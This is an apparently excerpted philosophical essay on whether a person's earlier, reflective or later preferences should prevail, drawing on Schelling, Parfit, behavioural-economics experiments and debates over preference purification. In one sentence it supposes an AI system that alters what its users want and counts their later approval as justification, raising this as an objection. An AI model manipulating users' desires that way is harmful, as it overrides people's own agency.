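Schelling at first thought this case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the men afterwards. Then he began to doubt what his thanks would prove, since his gratitude wouldn't show that the men had done right if they had burned somebody else to save his life. He is also in no danger of being burned, which makes it easy for him to say that he would want the iron. He tentatively concludes that he can't tell whether an hour of extreme pain is worth the life it saves, just as many economists think one can't compare one person's pain with another's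 pleasure. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but says he is taking sides rather than measuring anything.

This is probably too skeptical. Someone who needs a second painful operation has experienced both the pain of the first and the life that followed, so her decision to have the second is some evidence that the life was worth the pain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because memories of pain fade. Schelling raises this problem himself when he asks whether he would withdraw his thanks on hearing that his other leg needed the iron too.

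A helper's decision is often easier because the later self is impaired or poorly informed. A man who is freezing in the woods and too drowsy to feel cold may refuse to get up, and a companion should get him up anyway. Nadia, by contrast, is awake, sober and well informed at half past eight. Schelling treats appetites for things like tobacco as harder cases, partly because some attempts to quit are so sure to fail that the person would do better to stop trying. He also admits to a bias, since he writes only when he is awake and nobody speaks for the self who would rather stay in bed.

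Courts have mostly refused to enforce a person's decisions against her own later wishes. Schelling notes that an American can't check into a weight-loss camp and legally bind the managers to keep him there after he asks to leave. A contract needs a second party, who can always release the first. If Nadia promises herself not to smoke, she is both parties, so she can release herself whenever she likes. An army can hold a man to his enlistment, even if he joined to force discipline on himself, because it has its own interest in the contract. Otherwise the law mainly relies on delay, such as a required waiting period before a decision takes effect.

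Schelling thinks this leaves a gap and considers how to fill it. People might make contracts from which they couldn't release the other party, or pay a forfeit to anyone who caught them smoking. One danger he lists is that the wrong self might sign first, as if Mr. Hyde bound Dr. Jekyll to keep a supply of the drug. Another is that Nadia might learn that she was terminally ill and could smoke without further harm, or somebody might invent a harmless tobacco. Judges, employers and spouses could also demand "voluntary" vows. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation if she let herself be sterilized. He ends by favoring cautious experiments with safeguards.

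Schelling also questions whether a helper should look for the person's real self. Some patients beg at night to be allowed to die and are relieved at noon that nobody listened. Schelling argues that "both selves can be authentic", so the helper has to deal fairly with two opposed claims. In Nadia's case, fairness might favor a compromise such as smoking only on Saturdays. On the trumping view, there would be no reason to compromise, because her evening preference has no weight.

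### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Ahab and Nadia both return to their earlier selves, Ahab when the pain stops and Nadia at breakfast. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the earlier self may never return. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

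Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that this man can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man and not to him. Parfit holds that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be strong or weak. Where they are weak, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

This argument can also count against the young man. If the two selves are distinct enough that the older can't cancel a promise made to the younger, it is unclear why the younger may give away what the older will inherit. If they are not that distinct, then the man has changed his mind about his own land, as people are normally free to do. A defender could say that the wife's duty comes from her promise, not from who owns the estates, since people also keep promises to the dead. That seems right, but then the promise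 binds her and not her husband, and without it she would have no duty to refuse.

Suppose we reverse the politics of Parfit's story, so that a young conservative fears he will become a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estates away. A reader who sides with the young man in Parfit's story but the older man in this one is probably judging what should happen to the land. If so, neither story supports a general rule about whether the earlier or later self should prevail.

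### Arguments for each self

People usually trust the earlier self because she is calm. At breakfast, Nadia has no craving to distort her judgment, but she is calm partly because she isn't giving anything up yet. Schelling was suspicious of his own courage about the iron for the same reason. It would also be odd to prefer the young Russian for his calm, since he may well be the more passionate of the two men.

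Foresight is a better reason to favor the earlier decision. At breakfast Nadia can consider a whole month of evenings, while on the balcony she tends to think about one. Similarly, in the discounting formula, the extra three days hardly matter from far away, and the larger reward looks nearly twice as valuable as the smaller. If waiting doesn't in itself make a reward less valuable, that ratio is about right, and the distant view is more accurate. Someone who thinks that people may reasonably care more about the near future can reject that assumption.

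The earlier self may also have made a plan, and plans are useful only if people mostly keep to them. Other people may have relied on the plan. If the nobleman's peasants have turned down work elsewhere because they expect the land, he owes them something whether or not he still agrees with his younger self. Nadia's plan not to smoke involves hardly anybody else, so other people's reliance gives her less reason to keep to it.

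Nadia's desire to smoke at half past eight doesn't outweigh her decision at breakfast just because her later self has to sit through the craving. If she smokes, the Nadia who gets ill at sixty will suffer for it, and she has even less say in the choice.

A better argument for the later self is that she may have learned something. If Nadia finds out on Tuesday that she is terminally ill, she has a reason to drop the plan that her Monday self would accept. She has no such reason if the only change is that the packet is in front of her. So we can ask whether the later self has a reason that the earlier one would have accepted. This test works well for temptation and new facts, but not for the Russian. The older man may say that he has learned how hard it is to provide for a family, and the young man would answer that this is just how he expected to be corrupted.

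### What people do when they can bind themselves

Economists have tested how many people want to restrict their later choices and whether it helps them. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an experiment with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao that offered smokers a contract. Smokers who signed paid money into an account without interest for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got all their money back. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave it to charity. The average signer put in about 550 pesos (11 dollars), or roughly a fifth of a month's income. The experimenters randomly assigned 2,000 smokers to receive this offer, to receive pictures of the damage smoking does, or to be in a control group.

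Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11 percent) signed. After a year, the bank offered everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake, and nearly all agreed. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts those who didn't take the test. In the control group, 9 to 15 percent had stopped smoking. So the offer increased quitting by about a third, although 66 percent of the signers failed at six months and lost their money.

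It is less clear that binding people caused the extra quitting. In the last and largest wave of the trial, if we count everyone who wasn't tested as a smoker, about 59 of the 515 people offered the contract passed the test at twelve months. At the control group's rate, about 44 would have passed. Only about 9 of those who passed had signed the contract, so the signers can't account for all 15 extra successes. Giné and colleagues suggest that merely hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more possible. Chance may also have played a part, since the difference in that wave is too small to rule it out.

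Trials of saving are harder to interpret. Giné and colleagues describe an earlier trial at the same bank, in which customers could open an account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a goal. The account increased saving. But a customer might want to keep her money from her husband or relatives rather than from her later self, in which case her earlier and later desires need not conflict.

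People accept restrictions more readily when they are free and easy to set. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits on each of their apps, with any change taking effect the next day. Some could override a limit after a delay of up to twenty minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. The experimenters paid nobody to set limits. In the last three weeks, 78 percent of this group still had limits low enough to have restricted their earlier use. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits reduced time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. About half the time saved went to other apps.

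Applied strictly to people's earlier habits, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people later overrode the limits fairly often. But restrictions can also change what people want. In another part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people for three weeks to use the six apps less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others did.

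Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time their participants spend on these apps, a figure Brookings (2026) repeats as about a third. The estimate comes from a model, not directly from the experiment, and the participants were volunteers whom the surveys had guided through setting limits. The model defines a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, so it assumes that the earlier choice is correct. The estimate therefore measures how far people depart from their earlier choices, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

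Nearly three quarters of the smokers in Mindanao who were offered the contract said they wanted to stop at some time in their lives, so the 11 percent who signed were not the only ones who minded smoking. The others may have distrusted the bank, expected to fail, or believed they could stop without help. In the first two waves, some smokers had to take their deposits to a branch, and about 4 percent of them signed. Across all waves, about 12 percent signed among those the bank offered to visit. Convenience clearly affects whether people sign, and it has nothing to do with what they think of their desires. Someone who doesn't foresee her change of mind also has no reason to sign, though she may need the contract most.

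High uptake can mislead too. Allcott and colleagues cite research finding that people may accept such devices to please the experimenters or because they choose carelessly. They reply, among other things, that their participants kept the limits for weeks. When offered a choice between the limits and various sums of money, participants who had the limits were also willing to give up an average of 4.20 dollars to keep them for three more weeks. This is good evidence that people wanted to use their phones less, but it isn't evidence of metapreferences, because somebody who limits Instagram to twenty minutes may not mind enjoying it.

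### Self-binding treatment directives

During an episode of mania or depression, people with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment that they would want when well. A self-binding directive lets them agree in advance to treatment that they may later refuse. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues note in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022) that this treatment can include involuntary admission to a hospital.

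Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used an online survey that a British charity had sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis, 77 percent thought such a directive was a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against it. The researchers could use the reasons given by 565 of them. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 percent said their thinking is distorted when they are unwell. Among the 65 opponents, 40 percent said their thinking when unwell can be valid. One opponent wrote that mania makes them happy and productive, and that they wouldn't want a psychiatrist to take it away.

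Many respondents had relevant experience. Of those who gave reasons, more than 60 percent had been in the hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been detained. But only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, a figure that includes carers, and they read at the start of the question that some people think the statement is a good idea. The question was also about the idea, not about signing anything. Fewer people make formal arrangements of any kind. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, found two surveys in which about 11 and 17 percent had made a formal advance request for treatment, and about 10 and 6 percent a formal refusal. Neither kind of document is a self-binding directive, so these figures don't show that the 77 percent were insincere. In one of the surveys, people with a care coordinator or a support group were more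 likely to have made one of these documents, so many of the others may have lacked help rather than interest.

Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive should apply only once the person can no longer make decisions about treatment. They were endorsing something like the helper's decision about the man freezing in the woods, who had lost an ability he had earlier. Their answers give little support for overruling Nadia on her balcony, because she can still decide.

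### Changes that the later self endorses

People who recover from an episode can say whether they are glad somebody overruled them, but after some other changes, people never return to their earlier point of view. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, and they tell you no human can understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it and it changes what you fundamentally care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

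A person facing such a choice can't assign a value to the outcome by imagining it, and she doesn't know whether to judge it by her present preferences or the ones she would have afterwards. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become. Some critics answer that she could rely on how similar people have fared. Paul objects that if she chose only on such evidence, she would stop deciding her life from her own point of view. The critics seem right that the evidence helps her value an outcome she can't imagine, since patients sensibly rely on it when they choose a treatment they have never had. It helps less with deciding which preferences to judge by. The vampires are content by vampire standards, and a human might reasonably be horrified at the prospect of adopting those standards.

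If the later self's approval were enough to justify a change in desires, the hypnotist from earlier could justify what he did by making his victims glad of it, and so could an AI system that altered what its users wanted. But the earlier self's disapproval can't be enough to rule a change out. At fifteen, Nadia might have been appalled to learn she would one day enjoy gardening and early nights. If she came to like them by trying them, and nobody deceived her, it is hard to believe that she should have bound herself at fifteen to prevent it.

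Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), describes a case in which consulting the later self doesn't help. Suppose Nadia knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. She might instead compare how good she would find each life while living it. Say that as a wife she would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, and as a single woman she would rate marriage 9 and single life 7. She would then stay single, because 7 is more than 4. But this assumes that she would use the same scale in both lives, and Schelling's doubts about comparing a person in pain with the same person afterwards apply here too.

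A metapreference would not necessarily help either. Suppose Nadia wishes she preferred marriage, perhaps because she admires people who do. She can come to prefer it only by staying single, so getting the preference she wants would leave that preference unsatisfied.

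## Whether siding with reflection is itself a value judgment

Nadia wants the cigarette, so someone who thinks she should go by what she wants on reflection is favoring one of her wishes over another, though he may say he is only taking her side. We can ask whether he is making a value judgment, and also whether Nadia's reflection expresses values of her own, which it might do even if nobody else had an opinion.

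Charles Taylor took up the question as it applies to a person's own values in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). He starts from Frankfurt's second-order desires but distinguishes weak from strong evaluation of desires. Someone who evaluates weakly only works out which desires to satisfy, and wanting a thing is enough to make it good for her. If she wants both lunch and a swim, she gives up lunch only when she can't fit in both. Someone who evaluates strongly judges some desires worthier than others. If she wants to run from a danger but thinks running is cowardly, she can't resolve the conflict by rescheduling, because she can't both run and be brave.

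People can evaluate the same desire in both ways. Taylor describes a man trying to resist cream cakes. He may think that they will ruin his health and cost him other pleasures, or that it is undignified to give in to the craving. Nadia could likewise object that smoking leaves her short of breath, or that there is something abject about needing a cigarette at half past eight. Only the second objection is a strong evaluation. A metapreference she holds for no particular reason may not express her values at all, as Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring also implies.

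Taylor denies that people simply choose their strong evaluations. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance, and said that he could only choose. Taylor replies that the young man has a dilemma only because both claims already matter to him. If he could give a claim its force by choosing it, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one claim void. Taylor thinks people try to put into words what matters, and can do so well or badly. So Nadia might be wrong to think it abject to need a cigarette, even if she has sincerely thought so for years.

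### An argument that nobody can take sides neutrally

Even if Nadia's reflection expresses her values, an outsider who sides with it may not be making a value judgment himself. One could argue that he is:

1. Nadia has conflicting attitudes toward smoking tonight.
2. None of these attitudes shows what is best for her just because it is higher-order, calmer, earlier or later.
3. So anyone who says that one of them shows what is best for her needs some further standard.
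4. Any standard that could settle the matter is evaluative, because it implies that some things count for more in her life than others.
5. So anyone who sides with her reflection makes a value judgment.

This argument applies to people who decide what is best for Nadia, not to people who describe her. A biographer could report that she cared more about her independence than her pleasures without having an opinion on whether she should. Siding with her reflection may still be right, since a value judgment can be correct.

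Watson's objection to Frankfurt supports the argument's claim about higher-order desires, and Parfit's example of the nobleman casts doubt on any simple rule that earlier or later preferences should prevail. It may still seem better to favor the preferences a person forms when calm.

### When rules are too strong

In *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, Cowen (1991) argues against a general presumption in favor of a person's calm, disciplined side. He distinguishes a rule-oriented self, which tries to impose regularity on behavior, from an impulsive self, which favors spontaneity. He avoids calling the rule-oriented self "rational" because that would prejudge the question.

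Cowen's most extreme example is Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, study and bedtime to the minute. On his evening walk, Kant took care not to sweat or breathe through his mouth. He ordered his servant to wake him at five and never let him sleep longer, however much he pleaded. Cowen thinks many people, such as workaholics and compulsive cleaners, have milder versions of this trouble. He also mentions someone who stops scratching her face by keeping her hands busy and then develops a facial tic.

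Kant seems to have approved of his routine. He boasted that in thirty years his servant had never needed to wake him twice. So when Cowen says that Kant's discipline was excessive, he is relying on a standard of mental health that Kant might have rejected. The example suggests that a person can approve of rules that aren't good for him, but drawing that lesson requires a value judgment.

Cowen also argues that the impulsive self, like the disciplined one, makes plans. During the Second World War, the sociologist Robert Merton studied people who responded to a radio appeal to buy war bonds. Some had telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Like smokers who throw away the packet, they were precommitting, but they did it to protect an impulse from their later, cooler judgment.

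Some of these callers may have been acting on a metapreference. A listener who had long wished she were more generous would have good reason to call while her generous desire was strong enough to outweigh her other desires. Her metapreference would then favor the excited moment over the calm one. Anyone who sides with "reflection" has to decide whether to follow what the listener wants to want or what she wants when calm.

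Sometimes people's calm judgment favors the habit that outsiders expect them to regret. Cowen cites John Kennedy's research on qat, a plant chewed for its mild euphoria. Nearly 80 percent of North Yemen's population chewed it regularly, but fewer than half of the heavy users were dissatisfied with their habit or wanted to stop. A reformer who assumed that heavy users were like Frankfurt's unwilling addict would have been wrong about most of them.

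The users' approval may partly reflect how few other pleasures they had. Cowen says Yemenis who worked abroad often lost interest in qat, and those who were cutting down mainly wanted the money for consumer goods. One could reasonably trust a person's approval more when she has had more options. But a Yemeni who preferred his old afternoons with friends to an imported television could ask why the returning workers' preferences should count for more than his.

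Cowen says he relies on argument and anecdote rather than a thorough review of the psychology. His examples refute the claim that the rule-oriented self is always right, but they don't show how often it is wrong. He accepts that people who abuse alcohol or hard drugs may need the rule-oriented self to prevail, and he recommends balancing it with the impulsive self, for instance by occasionally cheating on a diet to avoid abandoning it.

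### Whom observers see as the true self

Outsiders often justify siding with one of a person's attitudes by saying that it belongs to who she really is. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied how people make such judgments. In one study, participants read about people who had changed, such as a father who used to neglect his children and now looked after them. Participants were more likely to attribute a change to the person's true self if it was for the better. In another study, participants' own moral values influenced which behavior they attributed to someone's true self.

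A third study described a man whose beliefs and feelings conflicted. In one version, he believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. In the other, he believes that it is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about it. People tended to find his true self in whichever attitude agreed with their own moral views. If they had thought that considered beliefs reveal the true self, they should have sided with his belief in both versions.

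These results show that observers often rely on their own values when they think they are describing somebody else. They don't show that observers have to, since a careful person might notice the tendency and correct for it. The participants were also judging who someone really is, which is not quite the same as judging what is good for that person. But the studies do suggest a useful check for Tomas when he says that the real Nadia doesn't want to smoke. He should ask himself whether he would also treat a contented abstainer's wish to enjoy cigarettes as her real desire. If he would dismiss that wish as a passing fancy, his claim about Nadia probably rests on his own view of smoking.

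### Treating the choice as a mistake

Economists try to avoid taking sides in a different way, by treating some choices as mistakes. People's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Their median was $7.12, although both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money.

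Many economists respond by trying to work out what a person would have chosen if her reasoning hadn't gone wrong, and they treat satisfying that preference as what is good for her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, taking the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a version in which the purified preference is what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They say policies based on it make people better off "as judged by themselves."

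Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose wishes are distorted by the psychology around it. Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If knowing this doesn't settle which is better for him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one at the front. In that case, there is no hidden preference for an economist to recover by removing Joe's errors.

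Purification may sometimes work, but we can't assume it will. We can tell from the students' valuations of the mug that something irrelevant affected them, but not whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In an experiment closer to Nadia's situation, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for the following week. Whatever time the snack was due to arrive, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. One could say that hunger distorted the afternoon choices, or that people who have just had lunch forget what it is like to be hungry.

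Thaler and Sunstein's definition seems to settle Nadia's case in advance by including complete self-control. At half past eight she is paying attention, knows the facts and can reason well. She lacks self-control only if we already think her decision at breakfast should control what she does now. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about a two-year-old who wants more chocolate. A parent may be right to refuse, but the child isn't making a mistake in wanting something that really is pleasant.

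Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raise this objection in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). If someone is more impatient about today than about next month, she could become consistent by being more patient about today or less patient about next month. Economists who treat her impatience as a mistake usually recommend more patience, but the inconsistency alone is no reason to prefer either remedy. Rizzo and Whitman also doubt that rationality requires perfectly consistent preferences, since people may still be finding out what they want.

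*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* describes an example from Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that shows how much the choice of remedy can matter. Suppose someone can have 2 units of enjoyment this year, 3 next year and none the year after, or she can have 1, 0 and 11. We can add that each year she gives later years only 12 percent of the weight she gives the current one. She then values the two plans like this:

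- This year: 2 + 0.12 × 3 = 2.36, against 1 + 0.12 × 11 = 2.32
- Next year: 3, against 0.12 × 11 = 1.32

She prefers the first plan in both years. The usual economic measure of her welfare removes the extra weight she gives to the present, so the second plan scores higher, with a total of 12 against 5. In the third year she would also think the second plan better. Most people would probably think so too, since 12 is much more than 5, but their reason would be that enjoyment matters equally whenever it comes. That is a plausible view about what makes a life go well, but it doesn't follow from the rule that preferences should be consistent.

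Defenders of purification can give up the idea of an agent inside the person. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes relying on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. An economist could then ask how Joe's preferences would have to change to be coherent, without supposing that a coherent version already exists in his head. This seems a good answer to the psychological objection, but it helps less in choosing between ways of being coherent. It also offers no guidance for Nadia, because her preference and her metapreference are already consistent with each other.

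Hausman's position is also less vulnerable than Thaler and Sunstein's. He holds that a person's preferences are only evidence about her well-being, and that economists should discount them when they are poor evidence. In his view, satisfying even informed and rational preferences is not what makes her life go well. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. But he needs some account of well-being to say which preferences are good evidence of it, and that account will contain value judgments.

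### Mistakes that people recognize

Some choices are mistakes by almost anyone's standard. Infante and colleagues mention households that, because tariffs are complicated, buy energy from one supplier when another would sell them exactly the same thing for less. Calling this a mistake still assumes something about what people want, but only that they would rather pay less, which hardly anyone would dispute. Similarly, if Nadia smoked only because she thought her brand was harmless, Tomas could correct her without having any view about how she should live.

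Errors of logic look equally easy to recognize, and the statistician Leonard Savage thought he had caught himself in one. He considered four gambles, which one can describe as prizes for tickets in a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 3** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
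| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. For the other eleven tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage concluded that he should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, though he still felt drawn to his original answer.

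Savage couldn't consistently keep both his preferences and his theory, but he could have given up the theory instead of the preferences. He said that a person has to decide such cases by reflection. But Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974) that most people who broke his rule went on breaking it after reading arguments for and against it.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck looked for a way to identify mistakes without imposing a rule on anyone. Subjects first said, with money at stake, which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had picked, the experimenters pointed this out and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict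 as it was. Many subjects wanted to follow the standard rules, and many changed their choices to fit them.

This is better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion would be, because the subjects accepted the rule themselves and could have dropped it. But some may have wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenters. The rules also concerned choices between lotteries, and people may have no strong feelings about lotteries to weigh against an abstract principle, whereas Nadia feels strongly about her cigarette.

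We could still try a similar procedure with her, using the trumping view as the rule. If she accepted it, saw that smoking tonight would break it and then left the packet in the drawer, she would be treating her choice to smoke as a mistake. But she might drop the rule once she saw that it required Bruckner's Kara to go shopping. The trumping view is also more open to dispute than Savage's rule, since someone can reject it without being confused about what she is choosing.

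### Using the person's own standard

If Nadia does accept the rule, Tomas can apply it on her behalf without accepting it himself. He may find her evening cigarette charming, but Nadia has judged that independence is worth more than ten pleasant minutes. This is a good reply to the argument that nobody can take sides neutrally, because it shows that an observer can apply an evaluative standard that isn't his own. Tomas still makes a value judgment when he decides that her standards should settle what he does for her, but people who disagree about smoking can share that judgment.

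The reply works only if Nadia has a settled standard. At breakfast she may think her reflective wishes should decide, while on the balcony she thinks life is too short for such rules. If Tomas goes by her breakfast view, he is taking sides again. Some people also have standards that a friend should hesitate to apply. If Nadia believed she deserved no pleasures, Tomas might decide that her happiness mattered more than her getting her way, and he would be using his own values.

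In other cases there may be no conflict left to settle. Suppose Nadia has already weighed her wish to be rid of the craving against everything else, as the integration view recommends, and concluded that she should smoke tonight. She then has one overall ranking, and someone who told her to follow her metapreference anyway would be disagreeing with her judgment rather than helping her follow it.

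### Deferring to what people choose

Tomas might try to avoid all this by going to the shop and buying whatever Nadia asks for. This may be the right thing to do, but it isn't neutral either, because he needs a reason to give her request more weight than her wish. One of several reasons economists have offered is that people are the best judges of what they will like. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, cites a study by Joel Waldfogel in which people valued their own purchases about 18 percent more, per dollar spent, than gifts from friends and family. This suggests that Nadia knows her tastes better than Tomas does, but it doesn't show whether her choice is a better guide than her metapreference.

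People can also like something more than what they chose. Kreitner (2021), in *Anti-preferences*, imagines a diner who orders chicken, gets steak by mistake, and enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed the chicken. The mistake makes her worse off if welfare is strictly getting what one preferred, but better off if welfare is pleasure. Kreitner says that preference satisfaction appeals to economists partly because it seems to avoid judging each person's idea of a good life. But an economist who uses it to measure the diner's welfare has taken a position on what welfare is.

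Others defend choice without claiming that it makes people better off. Fumagalli (2022) reports in *Preferences versus opportunities* that some critics of standard welfare economics would base the field on people's opportunities instead of their preferences. Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of purification, values a person's opportunity to act as she wants, whether or not her wants are consistent. This view gives Tomas a reason to buy the cigarettes, but someone who cares more about Nadia's health than her freedom could reject it.

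Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes that regulators start with a presumption in favor of people's choices about their own lives, provided they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. This seems sensible for energy tariffs, but in Nadia's case regulators would still have to decide whether a strong liking for something close at hand is a bias.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rely on choices alone. On their main criterion, x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. If Nadia sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains, the criterion can't determine which is better for her. It also becomes less informative as an economist observes more choices, because each new one may contradict an earlier one. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest discarding choices that people make when their attention or reasoning is impaired,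 but then someone must again decide what counts as an impairment.

### Asking people which choices they stand by

Ferreira proposes letting the person decide which of her choices to discard. In his example, Norah chooses an apple when she picks a snack a week ahead, but a chocolate bar when she can eat it at once. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't rank the two snacks, while an economist who trusts only deliberate choices would probably favor the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah which choice she would now want herself to repeat. If she stands by the chocolate and not the apple, he counts the chocolate as better for her. He calls her answer a stated meta-choice and describes such answers as an observable measure of second-order desires.

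Such answers do differ from what people expect to choose. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, an earlier paper by Ferreira, reports a survey in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave people hypothetical choices, such as between a job that allowed more sleep and one that paid more. They asked which option people thought they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers conflicted 28 percent of the time, and 33 percent of the time in a more controlled version with Cornell students. The reflective answer wasn't always the prudent one. One student had chosen in order to secure the future or please family and friends, and expected to regret it because life is short.

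In Ferreira's method, a meta-choice can cast doubt on a choice but can't replace it. If Nadia smokes every night but says she would want herself to stop, he concludes only that we can't tell whether smoking or stopping is better for her. This is more cautious than the trumping view, and probably wiser. But the method still gives priority to what she thinks at the time of the survey, so it might get different results from her at breakfast and while she is smoking. Ferreira defends this priority by appealing to individual sovereignty, which he takes to mean respecting the choices people want others to respect, rather than every choice they make.

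Sugden has two objections to using second-order preferences in this way. The first is that they give authority to a person's supposed higher moral self and could be an excuse for restricting her. Ferreira answers that such preferences needn't be moral, since Nadia may want to quit to save money, and that a government can take account of them without banning anything. The second is that preferences shift with trivial changes of context. The answers people give about their choices could shift in the same way, and Ferreira accepts that framing and dishonesty can distort them. Asking may also change what people want. Someone who has just told an interviewer that she wishes she smoked less may go home and smoke less.

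Ferreira would use the answers to direct help to people who say they want it. He suggests aiming nudges, which are changes in how options are presented, only at people who don't stand by their behavior. Heap (2016), in *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)*, thinks nudging would not have suited Hirschman, because it returns to the kind of simple account of behavior he opposed. Ferreira also suggests offering free consultations with specialist doctors to smokers who would like to quit, while leaving everyone free to smoke. Nadia could see a doctor on Tuesday and still have her cigarette that evening. Even this arrangement slightly favors her wish to quit, since nobody proposes similar help for people who wish they enjoyed smoking more.

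## What a person would want if fully informed

People can use only what they know to decide which of their choices they stand by. Suppose Nadia stands by her evening cigarette because she believes one a day is harmless. Her preference is considered, but it rests on a false belief. Some philosophers have therefore said that what is good for her depends on her idealized preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned without mistakes. Henry Sidgwick suggested a view like this in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls and Richard Brandt developed it in the 1970s.

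### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a second version, A+, of an actual person, A. A+ knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, can imagine all of it vividly, and never errs in choosing means to his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's position. Roughly, whatever would satisfy that want is good for A.

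Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking clear liquids. He would still want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to drink them.

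Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them. The same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus wants. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fit his interests better, which could be true even if Tad was just lucky to have those wants.

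It matters that Lonnie-Plus gives advice rather than simply choosing for himself, because A+ already knows everything and has no desire for more information, while A may badly need some. If Nadia copied her informed self, she would never ask a doctor anything. Michael Smith makes a similar point with Watson's example of a squash player who has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent. A calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual player to leave the court at once, because he can't be trusted near his opponent with a racquet.

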